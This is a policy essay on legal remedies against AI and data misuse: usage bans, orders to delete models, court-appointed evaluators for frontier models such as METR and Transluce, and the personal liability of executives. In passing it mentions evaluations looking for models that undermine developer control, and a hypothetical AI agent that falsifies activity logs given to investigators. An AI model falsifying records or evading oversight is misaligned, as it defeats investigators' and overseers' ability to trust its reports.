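Rite Aid's 2023 settlement restricted the technology itself, banning the company from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell its vendors to do the same. Before using another automated system to identify people by their bodies or voices, it had to test the system for errors and bias. It also had to shut down any such system if it could not control the risks.

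Compliance with a ban is much easier to check than compliance with a duty to take care, because almost anyone can tell whether a shop is using facial recognition. The ban also placed little burden on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that did not sell the technology and had stopped using it in 2020, more than three years before the ban. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, while the ban was still in force.

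A five-year ban would probably put a developer out of business if its only product were a general-purpose model. It would also take the model away from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom were using it harmlessly, and from every business that had built a product on it. A court would be very reluctant to impose such a ban over one kind of failure.

A regulator could ban a particular use of an AI product. In November 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. The company made that decision itself, but it shows that a developer can withdraw a product from one group and keep it available to everyone else. Age checks do make mistakes. A ban on a subject, such as advice about medicines, would be harder to police because users can raise the subject in many ways.

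### Deleting a model

The FTC has also made companies destroy models because of how they got the data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled many customers about whether facial recognition was on, and had kept customers' photos after they closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement, which included no fine or admission of wrongdoing, required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them.

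WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a similar case in 2022, also without an admission. The government alleged that the company's weight-loss app, Kurbo, had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW paid a US$1.5 million civil penalty and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

Requiring a company to delete its model is attractive because it takes away what the company gained. If Everalbum had been required to delete only the photos, it could have kept selling software built by misusing them. A company that expects to keep its model has little reason to ask permission before using people's data.

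This reasoning gets weaker as the wrongly obtained data makes up less of the training data. Suppose a developer spends US$500 million training a model, and 0.1 per cent of the training data came from children without their parents' permission. The model would be almost as good without that data. Deleting the model would destroy a US$500 million investment because of data whose proportionate share of the cost was US$500,000. That might be a powerful deterrent, but the court would be punishing the developer rather than taking back its gains.

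The developer also cannot easily remove the children's data from a trained model. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" particular material, but others have often recovered that material afterwards. Retraining from scratch without the data is reliable but very expensive. If the developer has published the model's weights, copies may be on thousands of machines it does not control, and an order against the developer will not delete them.

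In 2025, in the largest copyright settlement over AI, Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. That was a private copyright lawsuit, and a privacy regulator could ask for more, but the settlement suggests that negotiations are likely to end with companies deleting the data and keeping their models.

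For a general-purpose model, I think the workable order would require the developer to delete the data now and keep it out of the next model. Developers replace their models often, so the one trained on the misused data would be retired fairly soon without a sudden shutdown. The order would also have to bar the developer from training the new model on the old one's answers, which could pass on some of the same information. Deleting the model as well remains realistic for a small, specialised model like Everalbum's, where the misused data was the point of the product.

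### Who could examine a frontier model

FIIG could choose its expert from a large industry of security consultants, but very few organisations could do the same job for a frontier model. In 2026 the leading developers began giving some of these organisations access under voluntary agreements. Those agreements are the best available evidence of who might serve under a court order and on what terms.

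Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving the nonprofit METR employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

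A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its six weeks at OpenAI. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models undermine their developer's control.

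| | FIIG's expert | An FTC assessor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | FIIG and ASIC together | The company, with the FTC's approval | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who controls publication | ASIC, which will not publish the reports | The reports are not normally public, though people can request copies | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact non-public information | Transluce publishes, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
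| If the company ignores the findings | A court can punish it for disobeying the order | The FTC can seek penalties if the company has broken the order | METR can say so publicly | Transluce can complain to a board committee and say so publicly |

The first results from Anthropic show how much it matters who controls publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it for themselves.

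METR also disagreed with the company it was reviewing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. As far as outsiders could tell, PwC's reports on Facebook contained no comparable challenge to the company.

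Critics doubt that this amounts to independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, close social ties to the industry (which METR discloses), and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of OpenAI's choice of assessors but says the company has not met Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than promised.

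Paying the evaluator is another difficulty. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing costs and office space. FIIG also pays its expert, but it cannot change the terms without ASIC's consent, so it has less power over the expert than an ordinary client has.

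A court order could fix several of these weaknesses. It could name METR or Apollo as the expert, require the developer to give it access, stop the developer from ending the engagement, and send the unredacted report to the regulator. However, an order could not increase the number of qualified people. Six evaluators are a small team for a company with thousands of employees, and a regulator might object to an expert that the same company had hosted the month before.

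The court could also divide the work. After a break-in like those in 2026, an ordinary security firm could check the containment, and one of the few specialists would be needed only for the model's behaviour. The specialist might report that nobody knows how to fix that behaviour. The timetable in FIIG's order is workable only if fixes exist. An order for a frontier model would have to cover the case where they don't, for example by requiring the developer to keep the dangerous function switched off until the expert is satisfied.

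### Two executives and two kinds of liability

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's head of security. In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the FTC about an earlier Uber breach, he learned that hackers had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. He did not tell the FTC. Uber paid the hackers US$100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

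Uber's new management disclosed the theft a year later. A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a crime, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2025. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a US$50,000 fine. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, who was Uber's chief executive at the time of the payment and knew about it.

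The FTC accused James Cory Rellas of neglecting security at Drizly, the alcohol delivery company he ran, which lost the data of about 2.5 million customers in 2020. It alleged that Drizly had known of security problems for two years and that Rellas had hired senior people for other jobs but nobody to take charge of security. He and the company settled without paying a fine or admitting the allegations.

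The order, which the FTC made final in January 2023, still applies to Rellas if he moves to another company. He must make sure that a business collecting information from more than 25,000 people has a security programme if he becomes its chief executive, its majority owner or a senior officer responsible for its security. Drizly closed in 2024, so this part of the order soon mattered more than the rest. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming him because she thought the FTC was substituting its own view of a chief executive's priorities for his.

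### Australian directors: warnings without a case

ASIC has threatened directors with much the same thing for years. In September 2023 its chair, Joe Longo, said that a board that neglects cybersecurity creates "a foreseeable risk of harm to the company", and that ASIC could take action against its directors for lack of care and diligence (quoted in Comsure, *Watchdog warns company directors over cybersecurity failures*, 2023). Two months later he said ASIC would ask whether boards had invested in proportion to their risks (Insurance Journal, 2023).

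ASIC has yet to bring a cybersecurity case against a company's directors. HSF Kramer's *ASIC pursues AFS licensee FIIG* pointed out that the FIIG lawsuit made no claim against directors. In Allens' *A minute to midnight*, a 2026 podcast, the host reminded ASIC commissioner Simone Constant that the agency had been investigating possible claims against directors since 2024 without starting proceedings. Constant referred directors to her open letter and said that a board cannot leave the subject to its one member with a technical background.

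The law would allow a case against individual executives. Legalwise Seminars' *Cyber Risk, Corporate Governance and the Emerging Liability of Directors* argues that executives could breach the duty of care and diligence in section 180 of the Corporations Act by ignoring known weaknesses or approving misleading statements about security. Courts do penalise executives in other fields. In December 2026 a court imposed a penalty of A$300,000 on the former chief executive of the food company Noumi for breaching his duties (Neilson, 2026, *Court hits former Noumi CEO with $300k penalty*).

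Longo spoke of harm *to the company*, which limits how far his words apply to AI. A data breach usually hurts the company badly, but a lending model that wrongly refuses thousands of applicants may cost it almost nothing. ASIC would then have to argue that the directors had exposed the company to penalties and a damaged reputation. That argument is weaker when regulators rarely penalise AI failures.

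### What personal liability would do to AI safety staff

The argument for personal liability is that shareholders pay a company's fine, often years later, when the executive who saved on security may have taken a bonus and left. An order like the one against Rellas applies to that executive personally, and a chief executive who might have to sign a statement like FIIG's has a reason to ask questions beforehand.

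The main objection to personal liability is that people will stop writing down the problems they find, a fear raised by the charges against Timothy Brown of SolarWinds. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, went to trial, but Travis Kalanick, its chief executive at the time of the breach, did not. A head of security often lacks the power to delay a product or double a budget.

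The objection is weaker against the two cases that succeeded. Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach from an agency that was investigating his company, and keeping better notes would not have made him guilty. Rellas ran his company, and the FTC named him for failing to act on problems.

AI safety researchers are in a weaker position than either man. Suppose a researcher writes that her company's test for dangerous biological knowledge misses half of what it should catch. Her manager releases the model anyway, and the company tells the public that the model passed. If knowing about the flaw could make her liable, she would have been safer raising it in conversation than in writing.

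Her manager is in a different position if he approved the public statement after reading her memo. So is an employee who knowingly gives investigators activity logs that an AI agent has falsified. That conduct would resemble Sullivan's, and punishing it would not discourage anyone from writing an honest memo. Personal liability should fall on people who conceal a danger, or who have the authority to act on it and do nothing, and not on people who report it.

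California's SB 53 already partly takes this approach, since it penalises large developers and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A chief executive who also had to sign a statement could not claim ignorance. But chief executives who have to certify something tend to ask each manager below them to certify part of it first, so the researcher might still have to sign. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the chief executive to attach any unresolved objections from safety staff to the statement. Her memo would then protect her, and the chief executive would have to explain why the company went ahead.
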